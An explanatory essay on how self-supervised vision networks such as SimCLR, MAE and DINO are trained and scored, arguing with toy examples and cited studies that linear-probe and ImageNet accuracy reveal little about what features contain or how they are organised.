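# Whether downstream accuracy reveals what a self-supervised vision network has learned, and the measures proposed to check it

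## How self-supervised vision models are trained and scored

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. Supervised learning, the older approach in computer vision, requires a person to label every training picture, for example as a goldfish or a teapot. ImageNet, the field's standard dataset, holds about 1.28 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 such categories. A self-supervised method ignores the categories and trains the network on a task made from the pictures alone. It may hide part of a photograph and train the network to fill the gap, or alter one photograph in two ways and train the network to give nearly the same output for both. These tasks are a means of producing a network that turns any image into a vector (a list of numbers, often a thousand or two of them), which other people can use to recognise species, count objects or estimate depth.

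Training a network without labels does not show whether the network is any good. To judge it, researchers test it on a labelled task, called a downstream task, and report its accuracy. Researchers compare networks by this accuracy, and developers tune for it. What the accuracy reveals depends on how the network was trained and tested.

### Training by agreement between views

Joint-embedding methods train a network to give matching outputs for altered versions of one image. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which shows the parts clearly. The procedure takes a batch of photographs, 4,096 in the default setting, and makes two versions of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. These versions are the views. Each view passes through the encoder, here a standard convolutional network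 called ResNet-50, whose output of 2,048 numbers is the representation. A much smaller network, the projector, turns the representation into 128 numbers, the embedding. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, depends on the embeddings. For a view *i* whose partner is *j*, it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

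where *z* stands for an embedding, sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the temperature τ is a constant that the researcher chooses. The loss is low when a view lies much closer to its partner than to the 8,190 views of other photographs in the batch.

After training, researchers discard the projector and keep the encoder, even though the loss was applied to the projector's output. Chen and colleagues scored more than 10 points higher with the representation (the encoder's output) than with the embedding (the projector's output). They suspected that training pushes the embedding to ignore whatever differs between views, and that the projector removes much of this information, so the encoder can retain it. To check, they added rotations to the alterations, then trained small networks to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone. These networks were right 67.6%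 of the time when given the representation and 25.6% when given the embedding, where guessing gives 25%.

A finding about the embedding may not hold for the representation. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) keep the two terms distinct in *RankMe*, but other papers use them more loosely. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that public repositories typically offer only the encoder. Outsiders therefore often cannot compute anything that requires embeddings.

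### Collapse, and the safeguards against it

A network trained only to make views of the same picture agree can do so perfectly by outputting the same vector for every picture, without learning anything. This failure is called complete collapse. SimCLR avoids it through the denominator of its loss, which grows when different pictures get similar embeddings.

In a milder failure, the vectors still differ from one another but vary along only a few of the available directions. Hua and colleagues (2021) called this dimensional collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*.

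Singular values measure this. If the vectors have just two coordinates, each image is a point on a plane. Four images at (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) form a cloud that is long along the rising diagonal and thin across it. The first singular value is the square root of the sum of the points' squared distances from the centre, measured along the long direction, which is 6. The same calculation along the perpendicular direction gives 2. If the last two points move to the centre, the smaller singular value drops to 0 and the cloud becomes a line, even though both coordinates still vary. This is called dimensional collapse. If all four points move to one spot, both values are 0, because distances are measured from the centre of the cloud, and the collapse is complete. Embeddings of 128 numbers have 128 singular values, from which one can compute effective rank, a smooth count of the directions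 in use.

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, made this measurement on the embeddings of ImageNet's validation images, using SimCLR trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). A number of the singular values had fallen to zero, which was unexpected because pushing different photographs apart should spread their embeddings through the whole space. In simplified linear models, they traced the loss of directions to two causes. The alterations made to the photographs can vary a feature more than the photographs themselves do, and networks with several layers tend to settle on solutions that use few directions. When they trained SimCLR without a projector, the representation itself underwent dimensional collapse.

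Other methods prevent collapse differently. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) dropped the comparison with other photographs. Its loss combines the squared distance between the embeddings of two views, a variance penalty that applies when a coordinate's standard deviation over the batch falls below 1, and a covariance penalty on coordinates that vary together. The variance penalty prevents complete collapse, in which every image gets the same embedding. The covariance penalty addresses cases where each coordinate varies enough by itself but the embeddings all lie along a line. DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), uses two copies of the network. A student learns to match the output of a teacher whose weights are a slow running average of the student's. Centring the teacher's output stops one coordinate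 from dominating, and sharpening it stops the output from becoming uniform across coordinates.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced such devices with a single term that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with equal spread in every direction. Such a cloud has no collapsed directions, so in principle the term rules out both kinds of collapse. In practice, the term compares the cloud with a bell curve along randomly chosen lines, one batch at a time, and some collapsed batches can pass. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tried to construct such batches. With 256 embeddings of 64 numbers each, every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Adding more lines did not help the term detect collapse, but larger batches did. Ordinary training need not produce batches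 this collapsed, but Das and Chaudhari also measured embeddings during real LeJEPA training and found the spread uneven throughout.

### Training by filling in what is missing

The other family, masked reconstruction, needs no pairs of views. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced its main example, the masked autoencoder (MAE). MAE cuts a photograph into 196 square patches, hides 75% at random and passes the remaining 49 through the encoder, a Vision Transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches). A small decoder takes the encoder's output, plus a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The share of hidden patches has to be high because otherwise the network could fill most gaps by extending neighbouring lines and textures. After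 training, researchers discard the decoder, much as they discard a projector. Collapse is not a worry because the decoder could not rebuild a particular photograph from a constant vector.

I-JEPA, introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran et al., 2023), has features of both families. It hides blocks of the image, typically four, each covering 15 to 20% of it, and trains the network to predict the representations of those blocks from one visible block. Predicting representations lets the network discard fine detail that a pixel loss would force it to keep. It also reintroduces the risk of collapse, which I-JEPA, like DINO, counters by taking its targets from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's own.

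### Three ways to score the result

The most common measure is the accuracy of a linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder's weights, run labelled training images through it, and train one linear layer on the resulting representations. This layer gives each category a score equal to a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates plus a constant, and predicts the category with the highest score. The probe's accuracy is the share of unseen images it classifies correctly. For ImageNet and a representation of 2,048 numbers, the probe has about two million weights. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) attributes the probe's popularity partly to its weakness, because a linear layer can do little by itself and high accuracy must therefore depend heavily on the representation. With a ResNet-50 encoder, SimCLR reached 69.3% on ImageNet and VICReg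 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for the same network trained with labels.

Nearest-neighbour classification requires no further training. Researchers freeze the encoder and store its representation of every labelled training image. To classify a new image, they find the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to its representation and take a vote among their labels, often giving closer neighbours more weight. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs. They added this score because the other two varied a lot with the learning rate and similar settings.

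Nearest-neighbour classification is in one respect a stricter test than the linear probe. It requires images of one category to lie close together over all coordinates, whereas the probe can give an unhelpful coordinate a weight of zero. The two tests can therefore rank models differently. In Caron and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 encoders, the method OBoW scored higher than Barlow Twins under the linear probe (73.8% to 73.2%) but lower on nearest neighbours (61.9% to 66.0%).

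In fine-tuning, researchers attach a classifier to the pretrained network and train all of its weights further with labels. The score therefore describes a network that has changed since pretraining, which is why Garrido and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study. A fine-tuned score also means little without a baseline. A large Vision Transformer pretrained with MAE and then fine-tuned reached 84.9% on ImageNet, but the same network trained with labels from scratch reached 82.5%, so pretraining accounts for 2.4 points.

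The same change to a model can affect its fine-tuning and linear probing accuracy very differently. When He and colleagues deepened MAE's decoder from one block to eight, linear probing accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuning accuracy went from 84.8% to 84.9%. They describe the two sets of results as largely uncorrelated. Retraining only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, which they take as a sign that MAE's features are strong but not well suited to a linear classifier.

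### Why the training loss does not settle the matter

For joint-embedding methods, the training loss is usually a poor guide to the quality of the learned features. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists uninterpretable loss curves among the main obstacles to using these methods. The loss measures how well the network's representations of different views of an image agree, but they can agree without the network having learned useful features. Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, so a network can match them by colour alone. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut, which makes the task harder but improves the features.

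Chen and colleagues also varied the temperature and the scaling of the embeddings, and recorded how often the network picked out the right partner among 4,096 examples. Of the six settings, the one with the best linear-probe accuracy, 64.4%, had an intermediate success rate of 87.8%. Probe accuracy was 57.0% in a setting with 92.1% success and 58.0% in one with 59.1% success.

Loss values from different runs are often not on the same scale. The meaning of a given value depends on the temperature, and in DINO and I-JEPA the targets change during training. A lower reconstruction loss also doesn't guarantee higher probe accuracy. When He and colleagues hid patches in a regular grid instead of at random, MAE's loss was lower and its reconstructions sharper, but probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 66.0%. Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's loss does track probe accuracy, but this claim is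 still disputed.

Developers therefore use labels to tune their models. Garrido and colleagues observe that the published settings of joint-embedding methods came from searches guided by labelled accuracy, so labels influence the models even though training does not use them. A label-free measure, calculated as a statistic of the features, could end that dependence if it ranked models in the same order as accuracy does.

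Rank correlation is the usual check on such a measure. Say that five models rank A, B, C, D, E by accuracy, best first, and that the measure orders them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's rho works from the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four models are one place out, so the squared differences sum to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divides by the total number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Both coefficients run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. One large error can lower them more than several small ones. If the measure had put E first and left the others in order, rho would be 0 and tau 0.2. Neither coefficient takes account of the size of the gaps between models, so swapping two models that differ by a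 tenth of a point lowers it as much as swapping two that differ by ten points.

Even a measure with a perfect rank correlation would only predict accuracy, which bears most directly on whether a network is useful. Two other questions are what content its features hold, meaning which properties of an image someone can recover from them, and how that content is organised over the individual coordinates, or units, and the directions that combine them. SimCLR's 69.3% on ImageNet is a measure of usefulness and the 67.6% on rotations is a measure of content, but neither figure shows whether the information about rotation is concentrated in a few units or spread across all 2,048.

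## What an accuracy score can show about a network

SimCLR's 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet means that a linear probe, trained with ImageNet's labels on the network's frozen features, can correctly classify about seven in ten unseen ImageNet photographs. The score depends on the features, the probe and the data together. It also limits how much information the encoder can have discarded, because if the encoder gave a goldfish and a teapot the same vector, no probe of any kind could classify both correctly.

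People often read more into such scores. They take a higher score to mean that a network has learned more about images, or equal scores to mean that two networks have learned much the same. The argument against this has three steps:

1. A probe's accuracy depends only on its predictions.
2. Encoders can differ in content, or organise the same content differently, and still allow the same predictions.
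3. Trained networks do differ in these ways, and the differences have consequences.

Steps 1 and 2 are enough to show that a network's accuracy doesn't establish what it has learned or how it organises that information. Whether this matters in practice depends on step 3.

One reply to step 1 is that the choice of probe is also informative. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019), like the *Cookbook*, values linear probes because they are weak. If a linear probe succeeds, flat boundaries separate the categories, which is a fact about how the features are organised. This reply is correct, and a short calculation shows how much we can learn from such a success.

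### Why different features can give the same predictions

Let *z* be the representation of an image, written as a column of *d* numbers. A linear probe's category scores are then

$$s = Wz + b$$

where each row of *W* holds the weights for one category and *b* holds the constants. Suppose that a second encoder outputs *Az* instead of *z*, where *A* is any invertible *d* × *d* matrix, meaning that some other matrix *A*⁻¹ undoes it. Give the second encoder's probe the weights *WA*⁻¹ and the same constants:

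$$(WA^{-1})(Az) + b = W(A^{-1}A)z + b = Wz + b$$

Suppose a second encoder's features are the first encoder's features multiplied by an invertible matrix *A*. Any linear probe *W* on the first encoder then has a counterpart *WA*⁻¹ on the second that gives every image the same scores and therefore the same prediction. Likewise, any probe *V* on the second encoder has a counterpart *VA* on the first. The two encoders therefore allow exactly the same set of linear classifiers for every task, even though *A* can stretch some directions a thousandfold, shrink others and mix every unit with every other unit. The best achievable linear accuracy shows that flat boundaries between the classes exist, but it is the same for all of these layouts.

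One objection to step 2 is that real probes are more constrained. Researchers usually penalise large weights (regularisation) or stop training after a fixed number of steps. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, a probe with weights (1, 1) has a penalty of 2. If *A* multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, the weights that give the same predictions are (0.1, 10), and their penalty is 100.01. A penalised probe would settle on different weights and might make different predictions. If *A* is a rotation, however, the rows of *WA*⁻¹ have the same lengths as the rows of *W*, so the penalty and the predictions stay the same. Similarly, in nearest-neighbour classification, stretching the features can give an image new neighbours, but rotating or reflecting them preserves all distances and angles.

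Stretching can have a large effect on probe accuracy in self-supervised vision. In *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) took published encoders from six self-supervised methods and trained linear probes on each with the settings of three papers. The same MAE encoder's accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 32.3% to 67.3%, while the accuracy of an encoder trained with labels varied by only 0.6 points. The main cause was that the features of different methods had very different spreads. When Lee and colleagues standardised each coordinate before the probe, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the range for every method fell below two points. Practical probes do respond to stretching, but much of the response reflects how well the probe's training settings suit the scale of the features,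 so it is poor evidence of how the features are organised.

### Three encoders with the same score

Suppose every picture in a dataset shows a disc or a square, either striped or plain, with all four combinations equally common. Let *s* be 1 for a disc and −1 for a square, and *t* be 1 for striped and −1 for plain. Encoder A outputs (*s*, *t*). Encoder B outputs (*s*, *n*), where *n* depends on random speckle in the picture and is unrelated to shape or texture. Encoder C outputs A's features rotated by 45 degrees, which gives ((*s* − *t*)/√2, (*s* + *t*)/√2).

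| Encoder | Shape, linear probe | Texture, linear probe | Shape, best threshold on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shape and texture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B: shape and noise | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| C: A rotated by 45° | 100% | 100% | 75% |

On A and B, the shape probe uses the first unit and gives the second a weight of zero. On C, it adds the two units and divides by √2, which gives *s* exactly. The shape scores alone therefore cannot distinguish the three encoders.

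A and B differ in content, since nobody can recover texture from B. A and C have the same content but organise it differently. One unit in A gives the shape, whereas the first unit in C is √2 for a plain disc, −√2 for a striped square and 0 for the other two kinds of picture, so no threshold on it separates all the discs from all the squares. Real networks can differ in the same way. Rotating a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, preserves its accuracy but leaves far fewer units that match a named concept.

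Testing an encoder on several tasks reveals more about what it has learned than testing it on one. A texture probe is enough to expose B, and probes for a large set of labelled properties would reveal much more. If scores on different tasks rose and fell together, a few tasks might be enough. But each probe covers only a property that someone has thought to label, and no number of linear probes would distinguish A from C, because C is A multiplied by an invertible matrix.

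### Where high accuracy can come from

High accuracy from a probe that predicts shape does not prove that the encoder represents shape, because the probe may be using something that is merely correlated with it. Suppose that all the discs in a dataset are striped and all the squares are plain. A probe would then score 100% on shape even if the encoder output only texture. Testing on unseen images from the same dataset would not reveal the mistake, because the same correlation holds there, but testing on plain discs would.

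If the property a probe is meant to detect correlates strongly but imperfectly with another property, a researcher can measure how much the other property contributes to the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does so for language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore compares these probes with control probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The controls can still learn that early states usually succeed, but not which states at a given position do. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by about 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale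 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The same method would work for pictures. A researcher could shuffle the shape labels separately within the striped pictures and within the plain ones, then compare a probe trained on the shuffled labels with one trained on the real labels. If every disc is striped and every square is plain, shuffling leaves every label the same, and nobody can tell from those pictures alone which property the probe uses.

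High accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned, because a flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn almost any task from features that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this using the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic basis, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

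A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on the real grammatical task and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the grammatical task and 21.6 points on the control, so the slightly higher grammatical accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes more grammar than the linear probe found.

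An untrained-encoder baseline measures how much the training contributed. The researcher trains the same probe on features from the same architecture with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's learned word vectors but left the layers above them untrained, and a linear part-of-speech probe still scored 96.3%, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. The difference in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 for the untrained version and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers, so accuracy alone would understate what training added. Hewitt and Liang attribute the untrained version's high accuracy to its preserving the identity of each word, which is a strong predictor of part of speech. Word identity is harder to recover from the second trained layer, so a probe that does well there must be using other information.

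*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Random labels are easier to learn from a representation that makes word identity easy to read, so control accuracy depends on the representation too. The study's probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems the safest reading.

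These experiments concern language, and only part of the method carries over to images. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a random label for each one and use it again in testing. ImageNet's test photographs are all new, so a probe could not reuse random labels memorised for individual photographs. A control task for images has to attach its random labels to something that recurs, such as the object category. The untrained-encoder baseline works for images unchanged. SimCLR's rotation test also included a useful comparison, because the small networks did barely better than chance on the embedding and so were clearly not solving the task unaided.

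### Why low accuracy does not prove absence

Return to encoder A, which outputs shape and texture exactly, and change the question. Label a picture "yes" if it is a striped disc or a plain square, and "no" otherwise. This is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. A linear probe computes *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*t* + *b* and answers "yes" when the result is positive. To get both "yes" cases right, it needs

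$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$$

Adding these gives *b* > 0. To get both "no" cases right, it needs

$$w_1 - w_2 + b < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$$

and adding these gives *b* < 0. No probe can satisfy both conditions, so every linear probe gets at least one of the four kinds of picture wrong and scores at most 75%. The information is all there, and a probe with one hidden layer could reach 100%. So could a linear probe if the encoder had a third unit equal to *s* × *t*, although that unit would add no information.

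A more flexible probe is less likely to miss content, but it is also better at learning the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find which word in a sentence each word depends on. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. The second probe may have found structure that the first could not reach, but it also scored 93.0% on the random control. When Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the one with a hidden layer fell to 90.5%, slightly below the simplest probe's 91.0%. Only a probe with two hidden layers still beat the simplest one, at 92.8%, and its selectivity was just 3.0, so the evidence for extra structure is modest.

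A probe's training settings can also make it miss content that it could otherwise detect. When Lee and colleagues used DINO's settings, DINO scored 76.9% and MoCo v3, another self-supervised method, scored 47.8%. With MoCo v3's settings, DINO scored 70.5% and MoCo v3 scored 73.2%. The first comparison alone would suggest that MoCo v3's features lacked much of what DINO's contained, but the second puts MoCo v3 ahead. A low score on one kind of task also doesn't have to mean a low score on another. *Probing the State of the Art* (Resnick, Zhan and Bruna, 2019) found that models with weak linear classification could be strong at locating activities in time.

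Failure to detect information is therefore evidence that it is absent only to the extent that the researcher has tried probes that could have detected it. SimCLR's near-chance score for predicting rotation from the embedding is fairly persuasive evidence that the embedding lacks this information, because the same kind of probe succeeded on the representation.

### Equal performance with different internals

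Toy examples prove that encoders with equal accuracy can have different features. Whether this happens in trained networks is an empirical question, and most direct comparisons come from outside self-supervised vision.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every position draws the picture. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to produce the next set. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in standard layers without changing its computation. They then used gradient descent, the usual method, to train the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the skull, and the two outputs look identical.

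Since the only input is a position, one can also draw each unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves do not match until the output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network may widen the mouth or close an eye, whereas such changes in the trained network distort the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, even in large models.

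Features that look disorderly unit by unit may only be a rotation of tidy ones, as in Encoder C. Kumar and colleagues replotted the activity along its principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and also changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. This makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, though judging what counts as orderly relies largely on looking at pictures. Changing the weights also tests something that outputs alone cannot. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in everything one observes and still respond differently to an intervention.

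The cause of the contrast between the two skull networks is also disputed, because they differ in more than their training objective. Evolution also shaped the wiring of one network. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, reset its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. The result was partly organised, with many symmetric units, so architecture may explain some of the contrast. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models and bred another skull. Its internals were less fractured than those of the network trained by gradient descent, but did not divide neatly into features such as a mouth or eyes.

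Neither result contradicts the narrower claim that networks with equal outputs can be organised differently inside. Later work supports this claim without relying on evolution. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained two networks by gradient descent to draw the same butterfly. For one of them, they added a term to the training objective that rewards activity patterns a separate network can easily compress. The two networks' outputs were nearly identical, but the internal organisation of the one trained with the extra term followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely.

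In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) found that networks with equal scores but different internal organisation differed in how well they withstood further training. Their simplest example is the function |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetric V. In their hand-built network, changing one weight alters the slope on both sides at once. Networks trained from scratch usually lack such a weight. Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds on positive *x* only, alternating repeatedly between a new slope and the old one, and measured the error on negative *x*. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, although a large enough jump in slope damaged even these. Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage on images.

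It is much less certain how far this extends to large models. Kumar and colleagues point to inconsistent behaviour, such as GPT-3 adding up stationery correctly but not animals. GPT-4 does not make this error, and they acknowledge that its internals might have become unified or might only have better coverage. An error that a suitable test can catch is a difference in performance, so it is only indirect evidence of differences that performance hides.

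Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, studied small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits with labels rather than self-supervision. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence. Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and 16 of 20 pairs did.

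Mutlu compared their features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of features have the same geometry apart from rotation and overall scale. The matched pairs' CKA, averaged over two layers, was 0.139 below 1. In a longer run with five pairs, the gap had not closed after 50,000 training steps. It is hard to judge how large 0.139 is without knowing how much two networks would differ if they learned the digits in the same order from differently shuffled images. Some of the gap could also come from uneven stretching of the features, which affects CKA but not an unrestricted linear probe. New linear probes trained on 500 examples per digit differed in accuracy by only 0.09 points on average across the 20 pairs, so the digit labels were about equally readable after both training histories. The matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of test images.

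Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, also worked with supervised networks. They tested whether the nearest neighbours of an example in one network's hidden layer predict its neighbours in another's. In two-layer networks with plenty of training data, the error on new examples was much the same at every noise level, but the hidden layers of networks trained on cleaner data were more alike by this measure. They then trained a linear network and a nonlinear one on the same data, which followed a linear rule. The linear network had the lower error at almost every sample size, but its hidden layer was less informative, in that neighbours in the nonlinear network predicted neighbours in the linear one better than the reverse. The correct answer depends on a single direction in the input, and in their theory the linear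 network's hidden layer varies along only one direction. A network can do very well on a task by keeping little except what the task requires, much as encoder B does with shape.

For self-supervised vision, the closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Two of the encoders they tested, trained with Mugs and iBOT, have similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 77.5% and 77.2% with a standardised linear probe and 75.4% and 74.9% with nearest neighbours. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both to recognise car models, using three different training recipes. Mugs scored between 80% and 91%, while iBOT scored 92% with one recipe, 12% with another and 6% with the third. They traced this sort of fragility largely to weight decay, a pretraining setting that limits the size of the weights and has little effect on probe accuracy. The experiment shows that two encoders with nearly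 the same probe accuracy can perform very differently after fine-tuning. It does not show that their representations differ in content or organisation, because fine-tuning depends on an encoder's weights as well as its features.

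## Whether accuracy on one task predicts accuracy on others

Mugs and iBOT scored almost the same on ImageNet but very differently after fine-tuning on cars. A defender of accuracy could respond that this is a reason to measure accuracy on more tasks. Most people who download an encoder want to use it for a particular task, such as sorting photographs of seedlings or finding tumours, and they need to know its score on that task. An encoder that finds more tumours is better for that job, even if its internal layout is messy.

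A depth probe measures how well a simple model can recover depth from the features, which is what it means for the features to contain depth. Each probe covers one property, but a researcher can train dozens. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) froze the largest of a family of encoders from Meta, which has 6.7 billion weights, and tested it on classification, labelling pixels, estimating depth, matching points between photographs, finding objects and following them through video. An encoder that does well on all of these must hold a good deal of information about the scene.

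Testing a model on many tasks takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use ImageNet accuracy as a substitute for the other tests. This is reasonable only if models that do well on ImageNet also do well on other tasks.

### ImageNet accuracy as a stand-in

For networks trained with labels, accuracy on one task mostly predicts accuracy on others. But *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2024) reports that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other datasets drops significantly when the comparison includes self-supervised models.

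The first large study of the question was by Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*. They took 13 published self-supervised encoders and tested them on 40 tasks. Every encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's photographs, so differences in architecture or training images could not explain the results, although the methods did differ in training time and in how they altered the images. The tasks fell into four groups:

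- many-shot classification, with thousands of labelled examples
- few-shot classification, here a choice between five categories with 20 examples of each
- object detection, which means drawing boxes around objects
- dense prediction, which gives an answer for every pixel, either the direction a surface faces (its surface normal) or the category of the thing it belongs to (semantic segmentation)

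Ericsson and colleagues then computed Pearson's *r* between ImageNet accuracy and performance on each group. Pearson's *r* is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear trend.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Many-shot classification, linear probe | 0.93 |
| Many-shot classification, fine-tuned | 0.86 |
| Few-shot, datasets similar to ImageNet | 0.83 |
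| Object detection, encoder mostly frozen | 0.79 |
| Few-shot, crop disease, satellite and medical images | 0.61 |
| Surface normals | 0.43 |
| Object detection, fine-tuned | 0.33 |
| Semantic segmentation | 0.19 |

These correlations are rough estimates because they are based on only 13 models. By the standard formula, the 95% interval is about 0.78 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.93, and about −0.16 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.43. Ericsson and colleagues call the correlation for surface normals "weak but clear", which seems too strong. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much more reliable than the exact order in the middle.

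SimCLR-v2 and SeLa-v2 scored 71.7% and 71.8% on ImageNet, but when estimating surface normals, SimCLR-v2 had the lowest average error of the 13 models, 28.8 degrees, and SeLa-v2 had the highest, 39.6 degrees. On photographs of skin lesions, ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with accuracy at all. MoCo-v1, with 60.6% on ImageNet, classified 53.8% of the lesions correctly, while SwAV, with 75.3% on ImageNet, classified 47.1% correctly. The correlation of 0.19 for segmentation overstates the disagreement, because all 13 models scored between 25% and 30% and small differences decided the ranking.

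In *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Models* (2021), Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues tested 30 frozen encoders on 20 tasks. They sorted the tasks by whether the answer concerns the whole image or each pixel, and by whether it is semantic (what something is) or structural (how many things there are, how far away they are, how the camera moved). ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on other semantic, whole-image tasks, but weakly, and sometimes negatively, with accuracy on the rest.

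The most negative correlations were for structural tasks about the whole image, such as estimating the camera's motion. These correlations more likely reflect what the tasks require from the features than the form of the readout, because the small networks that read out the answers are much like the ones for ImageNet classification. If the form of the readout explained the correlations, accuracy on these tasks should have risen with ImageNet accuracy.

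The negative correlation could also come from differences in training data alone, without any conflict between recognising objects and judging motion. Kotar and colleagues' encoders had trained on different collections of images, including one of indoor scenes and one of frames from videos of people doing things. An encoder trained on indoor scenes will tend to do worse on ImageNet and better on tasks set indoors. In all four cases that Kotar and colleagues checked, the best encoder had trained on images similar to the task's. Differences in training data do not undermine Ericsson and colleagues' weaker claim that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to some tasks.

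### Different ways of scoring the same encoder

The ranking can also change when the images stay the same and only the scoring method changes. In *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022) compared six self-supervised methods on ImageNet and six datasets of finer categories, such as aircraft models and bird species. They scored the methods with linear probes, nearest neighbours and k-means clustering, which sorts the features into groups without labels. For the clustering score, they paired each group with a category so that accuracy was as high as possible.

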